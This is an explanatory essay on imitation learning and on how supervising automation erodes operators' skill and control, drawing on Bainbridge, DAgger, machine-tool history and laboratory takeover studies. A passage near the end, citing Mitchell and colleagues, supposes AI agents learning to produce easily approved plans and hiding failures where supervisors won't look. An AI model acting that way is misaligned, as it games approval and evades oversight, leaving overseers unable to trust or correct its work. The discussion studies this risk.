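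According to Dawes, people are good at this preparation. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival, because the doctors had noticed the right features but combined them badly.

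Dawes also tested how much of the judge's skill the model captures. He and Bernard Corrigan gave the same cues random weights but kept the sign of each weight, so that a cue that should count in favour of an outcome still did. In Goldberg's task, the random models had an average validity of 0.30, against 0.31 for the models of the psychologists. Giving every cue the same weight produced 0.34. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five studies that Dawes lists. Weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar answers as long as the signs are right. For two unrelated cues X and Y, for example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

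These results weaken the case that bootstrapping captures expertise. The gain came from having a machine add up the cues. The judges contributed mainly the choice of cues and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, which a short conversation with them might also have supplied.

Averaging several people's judgments also removes noise. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a validity of 0.35, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Goldberg preferred models mainly because of cost, since an expert who has been modeled is free to do other work. He quotes a blunter version from L. W. Dudycha and James Naylor, who wrote that "the human should be removed from the system and replaced by his own strategy", and neither proposal includes a person to supervise the model.

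### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning fits a machine to human decisions in tasks where each action affects the next situation. An operator who opens a steam valve too far, for example, has to make her next decision with the turbine running too fast, whereas a bad rating for one patient leaves the next patient's test scores unchanged. Engineers record each situation and the action the person took, and train a machine to predict the action from the situation. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

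ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, was an early example. Its small neural network received a coarse camera image of the road and produced a steering direction for a van. Later versions learned from about five minutes of a person's driving. Pomerleau noticed that a good driver keeps the van in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained no examples of returning from the edge. He therefore shifted and rotated each camera image to show the road as it would look from a van that had strayed, and calculated the steering that would bring the van back. The network thus learned only ordinary driving from the driver, and its ability to recover came from Pomerleau's calculations.

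Claude Sammut and colleagues did the same for aircraft in *Learning to Fly* (1992). Three people each flew a set course 30 times in a light-aircraft simulator, from take-off to landing. The researchers divided the course into seven stages and kept each pilot's records separate because their flying styles differed. For each stage and each control, a program built a decision tree, a branching series of tests (such as whether the aircraft is below a certain height) that led to a control setting. The trees could fly the whole course and land, and they flew more smoothly than the pilots, which the researchers called the clean-up effect. As with Goldberg's psychologists, fitting a rule to many examples had averaged out the pilots' inconsistency.

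### Why small errors accumulate

The recordings show a skilled operator's situations as well as her actions, and a skilled operator mostly stays out of trouble. Once a clone makes a mistake, it may reach a situation that does not occur in the recordings, choose badly there, and move further away. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound in this way until the total grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

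J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

π* is the expert's policy and π is the clone's. T is the number of decisions in a run. J is the expected total loss over a run, where each decision has a loss between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert encounters.

If each mistake loses one point and has no further consequences, a clone with an error rate of one in a thousand would lose an average of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 points over a run of 100 decisions. The worst-case bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 points, a hundred times as much.

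A clone that never recovers from a mistake illustrates where the extra loss comes from. After its first mistake, every later decision is also wrong. About 90 percent of its runs are faultless. In the rest, the first mistake comes about halfway through on average, so the clone loses about half the run. The average loss across all runs is about 4.9 points, roughly half the bound. An engineer who tests this clone on recordings of the expert will find 99.9 percent agreement, while a person supervising it will see nine or ten perfect runs for each one that goes wrong and does not recover.

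The bound describes the worst case. A van that drifts slightly on a wide, empty road soon reaches a position that resembles one in the recordings, and its errors need not grow. But Ross and colleagues point out that in some tasks the total error does rise with the square of the task's length, so high agreement with recorded decisions is not enough by itself to show that a clone is safe to run.

### Correcting the clone as it runs

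Ross and colleagues proposed that the expert should also supply the right actions for the situations the clone gets itself into. Their method is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineers train a first clone on the recordings.
2. The clone performs the task, mistakes included.
3. The expert goes through the situations the clone reached and gives the action she would have taken in each.
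4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone and return to step 2.

In step 2, the expert can also take the controls some of the time, which keeps a poor early clone from reaching situations that will never matter. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the method as ordinary supervised learning with interaction added, and notes that engineers need not retrain on the whole collection each time new answers arrive. With large models, they often make small adjustments instead.

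After enough rounds, the guarantee becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the clones reach, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, T is 100 and ε is again 0.001, the term uTε is 0.1, compared with 10 for plain cloning. The clone could still lose more than 0.1 points, because the constant may be larger than that. But the constant does not grow with the length of the task, so the advantage matters most in long runs. The error rate may also be harder to keep low, because the clone has to learn a wider range of situations.

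The size of u depends on whether the expert can recover from a wrong action. If she is off course for five steps before recovering, u is about 5 and the term rises to 0.5. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as 100. The term is then 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10, the same as the bound for plain cloning. Interactive correction therefore helps least when mistakes are irreversible.

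Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting-recognition task, and it outperformed earlier methods. In a kart-racing game the expert was a person, while for *Super Mario Bros.* it was a planning program that played almost perfectly. Unlike a program, a person gets tired of answering questions, and she has to say how she would steer a kart when her answers don't immediately affect where it goes. The number of rounds the theory requires also grows roughly with the length of the task.

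DAgger depends on a skilled operator's corrections long after the first clone has been trained, most of all in situations she used to avoid. If supervising the machine makes her less skilled, her corrections may also get worse.

### Robots and computer-using agents

Current robots learn from demonstrations on a much larger scale, and their designers have found several ways to reduce compounding error, one of which is to make fewer decisions. Tony Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a pair of low-cost robot arms, which a person first guided by remote control, to predict a long sequence of movements instead of one movement at a time. If each decision covers 50 movements, a task of 1,000 movements takes only 20 decisions, so T falls from 1,000 to 20. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the arms succeeded 80 to 90 percent of the time at jobs such as slotting a battery into a device.

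Another way is to collect more varied recordings. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a robot policy that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. The data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks, as well as recordings from other robots and material from the web.

In November 2025 the company described a successor, π*0.6, trained on more than demonstrations. The robot attempted tasks by itself, people took over by remote control when it went wrong, and a second model estimated which of the robot's actions had brought it closer to success. The company reported that this more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. The takeovers resemble DAgger, but they are easier for a person than labelling another driver's steering, because her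 hands are on the controls and she can see the effect of her corrections.

Computer-using agents, which operate ordinary software by reading the screen and moving the pointer, are trained with a similar combination of methods. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had used supervised learning to teach the model behind its Operator agent to read screens and click accurately, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to teach it to reason and correct its errors. Xinyuan Wang and colleagues published an open equivalent, OpenCUA, in August 2025. They recorded people doing more than 22,000 tasks on three operating systems, then turned each recording into pairs of a screen and the action the person took.

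Businesses also record office work. "Task mining" software from companies such as UiPath logs what employees do on their computers, usually to find repetitive routines worth automating. Other recordings come from people hired to make them. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for training its systems.

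When a system imitates human decisions, it matters to the operator whose work the engineers recorded. A caseworker who supervises a system trained on her own past decisions can at least compare its decisions with how she remembers working. A junior banker who checks a spreadsheet from a system trained on strangers' work has no such memory to compare it with.

### Outputs, processes and outcomes

"Trained on human data" covers several different things, and a single system can combine them:

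- Copying outputs means reproducing what people decided. Goldberg's models and Sammut's decision trees do this.
- Copying a process means reproducing the steps by which people decide. The expert systems of the 1970s attempted it by putting specialists' stated reasoning into rules.
- Optimising an outcome means adjusting the machine until the results are good, whether or not its decisions resemble anyone's.

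A machine that matches a person's outputs may produce them by a completely different process. Psychologists called models like Goldberg's "paramorphic" because a weighted sum can simulate a clinician's ratings without describing how she thinks. The same caution applies to newer systems that display reasoning. The OpenCUA recordings contain what people did but not what they were thinking, so the researchers used a language model to write reasoning for each action afterwards. An agent trained on this data copies both people's actions and a machine's account of why someone might have taken them, so a supervisor who reads the agent's reasoning should not assume that it came from a skilled worker.

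The game of Go allows an unusually clean comparison of copying human decisions with optimising an outcome. DeepMind's researchers trained one neural network to predict the moves of strong human players and another, AlphaGo Zero, only by having it play against itself, with winning as the goal. They reported in 2017 that the first network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero soon played much better. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games at no risk. These conditions do not hold for a turbine or a welfare office, and Goldberg recommended copying judges specifically for situations in which nobody has reliable records of the outcome.

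A machine optimised for an outcome can also be harder for people to accept. Goldberg had earlier found a simple formula that separated psychotic from neurotic patients with a validity of 0.44, better than any of the 29 psychologists. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried the formula and then dropped it because it made obvious errors. This is only one anecdote, and the clinicians presumably made errors too, but perhaps of a more familiar kind.

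A polyp detector, software that marks possible growths on the live video during a colonoscopy, mostly copies specialists' outputs. Usually, specialists outline the polyps in thousands of recorded images, and engineers train a neural network to reproduce the outlines. The network doesn't learn how the specialists searched the images, because nobody records that, and it doesn't learn from the outcome that matters to patients, which is whether they later develop cancer. Some developers use laboratory analysis of the removed tissue to confirm that a growth was what the specialists thought it was. The labels then rest on more than opinion, but they still omit any polyp that everyone overlooked.

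Polyp detection also differs from behavioural cloning in what the machine controls. The doctor steers the instrument and decides what to remove, so a missed polyp in one frame does not by itself send the camera off course, and the argument for compounding error does not apply directly. The detector may detect polyps that the doctor misses because it was trained on outlines drawn by specialists who could pause the image and consult each other, while she has to search a moving picture in real time. Studies that compare doctors with and without a detector measure the effect of the aid as a whole and cannot isolate the effect of imitation.

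## Why supervising a machine could erode skill and control

Engineers usually leave someone in charge of an automated system to take over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes this person worse at taking over and also makes takeovers harder. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works. In her account, designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The resulting job is an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designers may have given little thought to whether one person can do it.

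### Bainbridge's argument

Her case that operators will take over badly has five main premises:

1. Manual skills deteriorate when people do not use them.
2. Knowledge of how a process behaves develops through use and feedback.
3. Awareness of the current state of a process takes time to build.
4. People are bad at watching for events that rarely happen.
5. Operators have to take over when something is abnormal, which is when the task is hardest.

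The first four are empirical claims about people. The fifth depends mostly on how designers divide the work, so it can be true in some plants but not others.

Bainbridge cited studies of manual skill in which operators moved a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments, and the output moved smoothly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. Bainbridge reasoned that years of monitoring could turn an experienced operator back into an inexperienced one, particularly in the strength and timing of responses. In the crossover model, an operator with a crossover frequency of 4 rad/s and a delay of 0.2 seconds has a phase margin of 44 degrees. If lack of practice lengthened the delay to 0.35 seconds and the operator responded just as strongly, the margin would fall to about 10 degrees, and the operator's corrections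 would come close to sustaining an oscillation. The operator would also find it hard to tell whether the oscillation came from a fault in the plant or from misjudging the valve.

These studies compared beginners with experts, however, and Bainbridge cited none that followed experts who had stopped practising. Later research supports a modified version of the premise. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, report that skills fade with disuse, but those requiring mental effort fade more than mainly physical ones. In one test they cite, airline pilots' hand-flying was rusty but largely intact, while their ability to keep track of the flight had declined much more. People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of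 Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, accept this but point out that an emergency leaves no time for relearning.

Knowledge of the process matters more than manual control when a fault is unfamiliar, because operators have to invent a strategy from what they know. Bainbridge gave two reasons why monitoring might weaken this knowledge. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. She thought classroom teaching without practical exercises would leave operators with facts they barely understood and soon forgot. Her claim that this knowledge develops "only" through use and feedback is probably too strong, since operators who predict the next vibration reading before looking at it get feedback without touching the controls. But the monitoring job doesn't require them to make such predictions. Bainbridge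 also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to acquire.

Bainbridge's evidence on awareness came from shift changes. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. According to Bainbridge, they built up a set of predictions and decisions that would be useful later, not a list of readings. An operator starting a turbine by hand might remember that the bearing was slow to warm up, so she should wait longer before the next increase in speed. Someone who takes over suddenly from the computer sees the same readings but has not yet drawn that conclusion. The early arrivals suggest that operators found the time useful, but they don't show how much worse people perform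 without it, which experimenters have since measured directly.

The premise about rare events had the best experimental support when Bainbridge wrote. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving in small steps around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and a little over a quarter after that. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that plants need automatic alarms to do it. Her claim is stronger than Mackworth's results support, since his observers still caught nearly three quarters of the jumps. But the jumps came many times an hour, while a well-run turbine may go months without a serious fault. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Plants sometimes make operators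 keep a written log so that they look at the instruments, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Plants differ in whether operators take over under abnormal conditions. If a company automates normal running but leaves start-up to the operator, she regularly practises a demanding but familiar task. The kiln operators who ran the plant for the equivalent of several weeks a year had more practice than someone whose computer fails once in five years. Bainbridge recognised this, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also described how automation can make a fault worse before anyone notices it. If a steam valve is slowly clogging, the computer opens it a little further each day and the turbine's speed stays normal. The operator sees a problem only when the valve is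 fully open and the computer can no longer compensate.

Even if all five premises hold, automation can still make a plant safer overall. Suppose a manual plant has 100 dangerous disturbances a year and its operators handle 99 percent of them, which leaves one accident a year. A computer then takes over 95 of the disturbances. The operators are now out of practice and handle only 90 percent of the remaining five. They fail ten times as often when they are needed, yet the plant has one accident every two years instead of one a year. Automation can also help in an emergency. Bainbridge cited a study by Gunnar Johannsen and William Rouse in which pilots reported planning more deeply with an autopilot when something was wrong with the aircraft, perhaps because they no longer had to steer while they thought. They reported planning less deeply in bad external conditions, which the autopilot was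 handling.

### Checking decisions that are hard to follow

Even a supervisor who never takes over is supposed to notice bad decisions by the machine, which Bainbridge thought was often unreasonable to expect. Companies install computers because the machines can make decisions faster than people, take more factors into account and apply criteria more precisely. An operator cannot repeat the calculation while the process is running, so she can judge only in a general way whether the result looks acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

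Bainbridge inferred that if an operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and criteria she can understand, at a rate she can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the computer's steps to find the source of the disagreement. This argument is mainly logical, and it applies when the only way to judge a decision is to make it again. For example, an operator can see that a turbine's rotor has reached its target speed without knowing how the computer chose the valve setting, but she can't tell from the speed whether the computer has been heating the metal too fast, which may shorten the turbine's life without any visible sign that day.

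Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge described a study by Arye Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) see the same difficulty with AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. These agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than people can meaningfully review them. Users who are repeatedly asked for permission often stop paying close attention to what they approve. They have formal authority over every step, but their effective control depends on how many steps they can assess.

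### The Fitts list

Designers had an older method for deciding what to leave to the operator. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues published a report on air navigation and traffic control that compared the abilities of people and machines. They judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing several things at once. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), the list later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts's team considered the comparison incomplete, and Jamieson and Skraaning note that the team saw a need for a research programme to collect the necessary data on human performance.

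Following the list would mean giving the turbine's start-up sequence to the computer and leaving unusual readings to the operator. But the operator learned to recognize unusual readings by starting the turbine. If she stops doing that routine work, she may gradually lose the advantage over the computer that justified leaving those readings to her.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object more generally to treating automation as a substitution, in which a machine takes over part of a job and leaves the rest unchanged. They argue that automation's real effects are qualitative, because it transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. For example, a turbine operator whose computer runs the start-up has to learn when to distrust it. They think designers should worry less about who does what and more about how to make people and machines "get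 along together".

Designers still have to decide whether a person or a computer moves the valve, and they can reasonably start by comparing what each does well. Fitts's report itself raised several of the problems that Bainbridge later described. The objection is most convincing when designers use the comparison to predict how the job will go after automation, because the comparison measures operators who still do the whole job. A design team could address this by retesting operators after they have worked with the automation for a year.

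Skills can also become inadequate without fading. In *Ontological deskilling*, Germenis (2026) argues that this is happening to doctors who learned medicine through established disease categories, because newer methods regroup patients by molecular markers and predicted risk. If he is right, a doctor could pass a test of her old diagnostic skill and still be poorly prepared to diagnose her current patients.

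### Machinists and managers

Bainbridge treated the loss of skill as an unwanted side effect, but the American writer Harry Braverman thought employers had a motive for it. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that owners and managers deskill jobs by breaking skilled work into simpler tasks, because less skilled workers are cheaper and easier to control. An employer with this motive has little reason to pay for the practice that would keep operators skilled.

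In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) tested a similar idea on the history of automatic machine tools, which cut metal parts to shape. Machinists traditionally controlled the cutting with cranks and levers, judging it by hand, ear and eye. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric and a few smaller companies developed a system called record-playback. A machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. This was an early form of imitation from recorded actions, though the tape could only repeat the recorded movements, not adapt them to a new part.

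Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed numerical control for the US Air Force from 1949. Programmers in an office described the part mathematically, calculated the path of the cutting tool, and translated it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. The engineers had expected to reproduce a machinist's skill easily, but programming turned out to be the main obstacle. Manufacturers abandoned record-playback, which copied a machinist's movements, even though it could make parts as accurately as numerical control, to within a thousandth of an inch, and needed neither programmers nor large computers.

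Noble's explanation is that record-playback left the machinist in charge. A consulting engineer who worked on both systems at General Electric told him that the machinist kept control of speeds, cuts and output with record-playback, while numerical control gave that control to management. Someone who saw a demonstration of record-playback reportedly asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". In a 1968 British study that Noble cites, machinists kept their old pay scale and control of the whole machining process only where factories used record-playback or a similarly simple system. The study found just six record-playback machines.

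Noble gives several other explanations for this history. Some aircraft parts required cutting along four or five axes at once, which record-playback could not do. Numerical control also promised larger savings on templates and on the fixtures that hold a part in place. The Air Force had spent at least $62 million on it by 1959 and paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories, so companies had strong reasons to adopt it whatever they thought of machinists. Noble says he emphasises managerial control because other accounts leave it out. Noble (2011) describes *Forces of Production*, a reissue of his 1984 book on the same history, as a contribution to the labour movement. The Society for the History of Technology's memorial, *David Noble*, calls the book's reception "distinctly polarized".

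Noble's evidence on how companies used the machines is harder to explain by subsidies or difficult parts. At a plant in Connecticut, he asked two managers why operators didn't write their own programs, since much of the programming was simple. They replied that operators couldn't understand the programming language. When Noble pointed out that operators often read the tapes to anticipate mistakes, the managers eventually admitted that they didn't want operators to program. Noble also describes a workplace experiment in which machinists worked without foremen, scheduled their own parts and received some training in programming. Morale improved, and absences and wasted parts declined, but the company ended the experiment after a few years. Noble selected these few cases, so they can't establish how common such decisions were, but they do show that some companies kept operators away from work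 they could probably have learned.

The history of machine tools also suggests that imitating workers does not always take control away from them. Record-playback copied a machinist but left her in control of the process, because each new part required her to make another recording. Numerical control moved that control to an office without copying anyone. If a company can record its best machinist once and reuse the tape for years, she loses her bargaining power and most of her practice. Kurt Vonnegut, who worked as a publicist at General Electric and saw its record-playback lathe, imagined this outcome in his novel *Player Piano*. The former bankers who now build financial models to train AI systems will be in a similar position if those systems eventually stop needing new examples.

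### Jobs that require more skill

Some researchers deny that automation usually makes jobs less skilled. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School described workplaces that had recently computerized. They included three paper mills, a pharmaceutical company, a bank, an insurance company and a telecommunications company, according to the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*. Operators in the mills had judged pulp partly by touch and smell. After the change, they sat in control rooms and had to work out the pulp's state from numbers on a screen. Zuboff called this new ability to reason about a process from data "intellective" skill.

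Zuboff also distinguished automating, where a company has a machine do the work, from what she called "informating". The same machine records what is happening, and the company can share this information with workers so that they understand the process better. At a mill she called Tiger Creek, production workers could at first see the same cost and price figures as the managers, and used them to make profitable changes to the process. This suggests that operators can gain control over larger decisions when a machine takes over the smaller ones. It also fits Noble's view that the result depends on what managers allow.

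Zuboff's interviews and observations are good evidence that some jobs came to require more reasoning, but they do not measure what operators could do with the computers switched off. Operators' old knowledge of pulp could have faded while they developed the new skill. *The emperor's new information economy* describes the end of physical work as a loss as well as a relief, because workers had developed their craft through the same labour that exhausted them. The gains in skill may also be uneven. In a British study that the sociologist Duncan Gallie published in 1991, most non-manual and skilled manual workers thought their jobs had come to require more skill, while most other manual workers thought the skill they needed had stayed the same or declined. The study recorded workers' own judgements about their jobs and did not test what they could do unaided.

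Bainbridge, Braverman and Zuboff can all be partly right about the same plant. The operator's manual skill may fade while the company simplifies her job, or her job may become harder in ways her old skill does little to prepare her for.

### Whether imitation matters in itself

The arguments so far apply whether or not the machine imitates a person. An operator loses practice at the valve even if the computer calculates its own movements instead of copying hers. But imitation might add to the harm in at least three ways.

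Macnamara and colleagues propose that AI assistants will cause more skill loss than older automation. They reason that AI assistants are designed to mimic expert judgement, that experts who use them practise their own judgement less, and that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. They also think experts may not notice the loss. A surgeon who operates successfully with an AI assistant has no warning that her skills are fading, whereas one who has stopped operating knows she is out of practice. A trainee may improve quickly with an assistant and then do worse without it than someone who never had one. The paper is theoretical, and in 2024 they knew of no studies of how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

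The argument is plausible, but it depends on which part of the work the machine takes over, not on how engineers built it. A program that learned to detect cancers from laboratory results would take over as much of a radiologist's judgement as one that copied other radiologists. Imitation matters here mainly because it extends automation to work that nobody knows how to write rules for. Machines can therefore take over more judgement, even if an imitating machine is no worse for its supervisor than any other machine doing the same task.

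Warnings that tools weaken human abilities go back to Plato, whose Socrates feared that writing would make people forgetful, which could be a reason to doubt them. Margondai and colleagues argue that current AI is different because it can take over analysis and decision-making in general, while writing and calculators took over narrow functions. They add that an adaptive assistant's model of its user improves as she practises less. This would be a distinctive effect of imitation, but only in systems that retain information about their users. The theory is untested, and a system can learn a user's preferences without learning what she is skilled at.

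A machine that imitates people may also lead its supervisor to trust it too much. In studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite, people took ChatGPT's fluent style or its citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that an AI agent would do what its stated plan said. But these studies concern how the output looks, and a machine can present decisions in fluent prose without having reached them as a person would. People also rely too much on automation that looks nothing like a person. Macnamara and colleagues cite a review in which some users kept following aids so inaccurate that they would have done better with none. To isolate the effect of a familiar appearance, an experimenter would have to present identical decisions in different styles.

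Shared mistakes are a more direct reason for concern. Suppose a caseworker and a machine each make a yes-or-no decision on the same 1,000 applications, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 10 applications. If the caseworker decides every case herself before comparing answers, she will disagree with the machine on its other 90 errors and have a chance to catch them. But if the machine learned from her decisions and they share 60 errors, she will disagree with it on only 40. The machine mostly picks up her consistent mistakes, which she is least likely to notice. Some overlap would occur without imitation because some cases are hard for everyone, so only the additional overlap is due to imitation.

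The third possible harm concerns later versions of the machine. Mitchell and colleagues describe what they call a potential feedback loop:

1. People who supervise AI agents become tired or lose track of what the agents are doing.
2. They approve plans quickly, especially plans that come with a confident explanation.
3. Developers treat these approvals as evidence of success and use them to train or evaluate the agents.
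4. The agents learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, and supervisors scrutinise them even less.

This can happen unintentionally whenever a developer wants correct work but rewards approval. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, of which 10 are faulty. An alert supervisor approves the 90 sound plans and rejects eight of the faulty ones, so about 2 percent of the approved plans are faulty. If a tired supervisor approves the same sound plans but rejects only three of the faulty ones, that share rises to about 7 percent. Training on the tired supervisor's approvals would reward faulty plans more often. An agent that could predict what the supervisor won't inspect might also learn to hide its failures there.

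Mitchell and colleagues support individual steps of the loop with other research but do not show the whole loop operating. The loop depends more on the source of the training signal than on imitation. A clone trained through interactive correction would copy a supervisor's faded skill directly, whereas the machine in the loop optimises for her approval and need not act as she would. A turbine computer trained on measured bearing wear would avoid both problems if the measurements were good. Developers increasingly replace human feedback with feedback from other AI models. Mitchell and colleagues think this weakens human feedback as a corrective, although it would also reduce the influence of tired supervisors.

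The case for imitation starts from Bainbridge's point about computers using methods a person can follow. If a turbine computer holds the rotor at the same speeds its operator would have, she can predict what it will do next and will notice when it does something else. Her judgement also becomes a more sensible standard for the computer's decisions, because the company has chosen to reproduce human practice rather than replace it with something people cannot assess. Experimenters have tested parts of this idea with machines matched to an operator's own strategy.

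Copying an operator's decisions is not enough to secure this benefit. A neural network can reproduce her valve movements without using any of her reasons, and it may act too fast for her to follow even if she would have made each movement herself. A machine that follows her stated rules is easier to trace, but she may still be unable to predict its exact commands, as with the fuzzy kiln controller. A machine whose commands are calculated from the properties of the metal could be easier to supervise than either if its display showed the temperature limit it was set to stay within.

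When imitation makes a machine predictable, the operator can more easily notice when it departs from her usual practice, but this doesn't help her when that practice is wrong. How useful predictability is to her therefore depends on whether the machine's errors are mostly failures to copy people or copies of people's mistakes.

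## Laboratory experiments on taking over from automation

Bainbridge's evidence about sudden takeovers was indirect and came from shift changes. Experimenters have since tested takeovers directly by having people work with an automated aid, making the aid fail, and measuring how long people take to notice the failure or how well they perform without the aid. Because experimenters assign participants to levels of automation, differences in performance are unlikely to come from differences between the people. However, most participants have been students, and the tasks were usually new to them.

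### A navigation aid that fails

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published the experiment most closely associated with the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Students chose routes in a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system. The researchers compared all five levels of their automation scale, from no automation to full automation. Then the expert system failed, and the students had to choose routes unaided. The researchers timed these decisions and measured the students' situation awareness.

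Students who had worked with more automation generally took longer to decide after the failure, and they had also been less aware of the situation before it. Other researchers later calculated a rank correlation of −0.84 between the level of automation and performance after the failure, where −1 would mean that every increase in automation made recovery worse. The level of automation had the same correlation with situation awareness. Rank correlations use only the order of the groups, so they do not show how many seconds the students lost.

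Students under full automation knew the basic facts about as well as the others, but they understood less of what the facts meant for the choice of route. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a computer pick a route can read the distances and traffic figures without making the comparisons they would need to pick one themselves.

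All the automated conditions used the same expert system, so the differences between them came from how much of the decision the students kept. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effects of automation, but not about whether imitating human decisions adds to them.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had thirty people do a control task in which the situation kept changing. They divided the work into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and gave different parts to the computer. Having the computer carry out the actions helped most while the computer was working, but people who had stopped carrying them out themselves recovered worse when it failed. Having the computer choose between the options raised situation awareness.

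One explanation is that people who no longer have to choose can pay more attention to the situation. In a later experiment, published in 2004, Kaber and Endsley gave people a second task, and this advantage disappeared. Real operators usually have a second task, and a turbine operator who no longer adjusts the valve may well spend the time on the telephone.

### Missing the failure

Endsley and Kiris measured how quickly people made decisions once the aid was gone. Operators also have to notice that loss, which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied with a simulation of some of a pilot's work. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel in several tanks and were responsible for a set of engine gauges. A computer monitored the gauges and corrected faults, but it missed some, which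 participants were supposed to catch.

The computer's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants caught only about a third of the computer's misses when its reliability was constant, as an engineer would normally want, but about four fifths when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

Parasuraman and colleagues called this automation-induced complacency and described their results as the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance. When participants had only the gauges to monitor, they caught the failures the automation missed very efficiently, regardless of how its reliability varied. Their detection was poor when they were also attending to the joystick and the fuel, so it can't be explained simply by the inability to watch for rare events seen in Mackworth's clock experiment.

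"Complacency" may be too harsh a word for this, since a person with three tasks has good reason to check the automated one less often. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency, because even an operator who checks the gauges as often as she should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often she should check and then find that she checked less. The missed failure is still dangerous, but the better remedy may be to give her fewer other tasks rather than tell her to be more careful.

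The two experiments probably involve different mechanisms. The students in the navigation task were slow to decide even without a competing task, whereas the participants with the gauges did well when they had nothing else to do. Relieving an operator of other duties might therefore prevent missed failures but still leave her slow to work out how to respond to them.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, finds complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The claim about training may be too strong, because it covers training that nobody has yet tried, but the review gives little reason to expect that telling operators to stay alert will be enough.

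Most experiments also make failures far more common than they are in real work. An experimenter who has each participant for two hours will usually schedule several failures, and participants tend to miss the first but get better at catching later ones. An operator whose computer last failed three years ago is like a participant who hasn't yet seen a failure, so averages over a whole session probably overstate how watchful she would be.

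### Eighteen experiments combined

By the early 2010s there were enough experiments to compare, but their results conflicted. Some found that more automation made people worse at coping with failure, others found no effect, and others found that intermediate levels worked best. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 of the experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis.

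They first had to rank very different machines by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more within one of the four stages from acquiring information to carrying out the action, covered more stages, or reached a later one. Working without automation always ranked lowest. They didn't try to measure how much more automated one system was than another, and none of the 18 experiments required them to compare a system that did a great deal at an early stage with one that did a little at a late stage.

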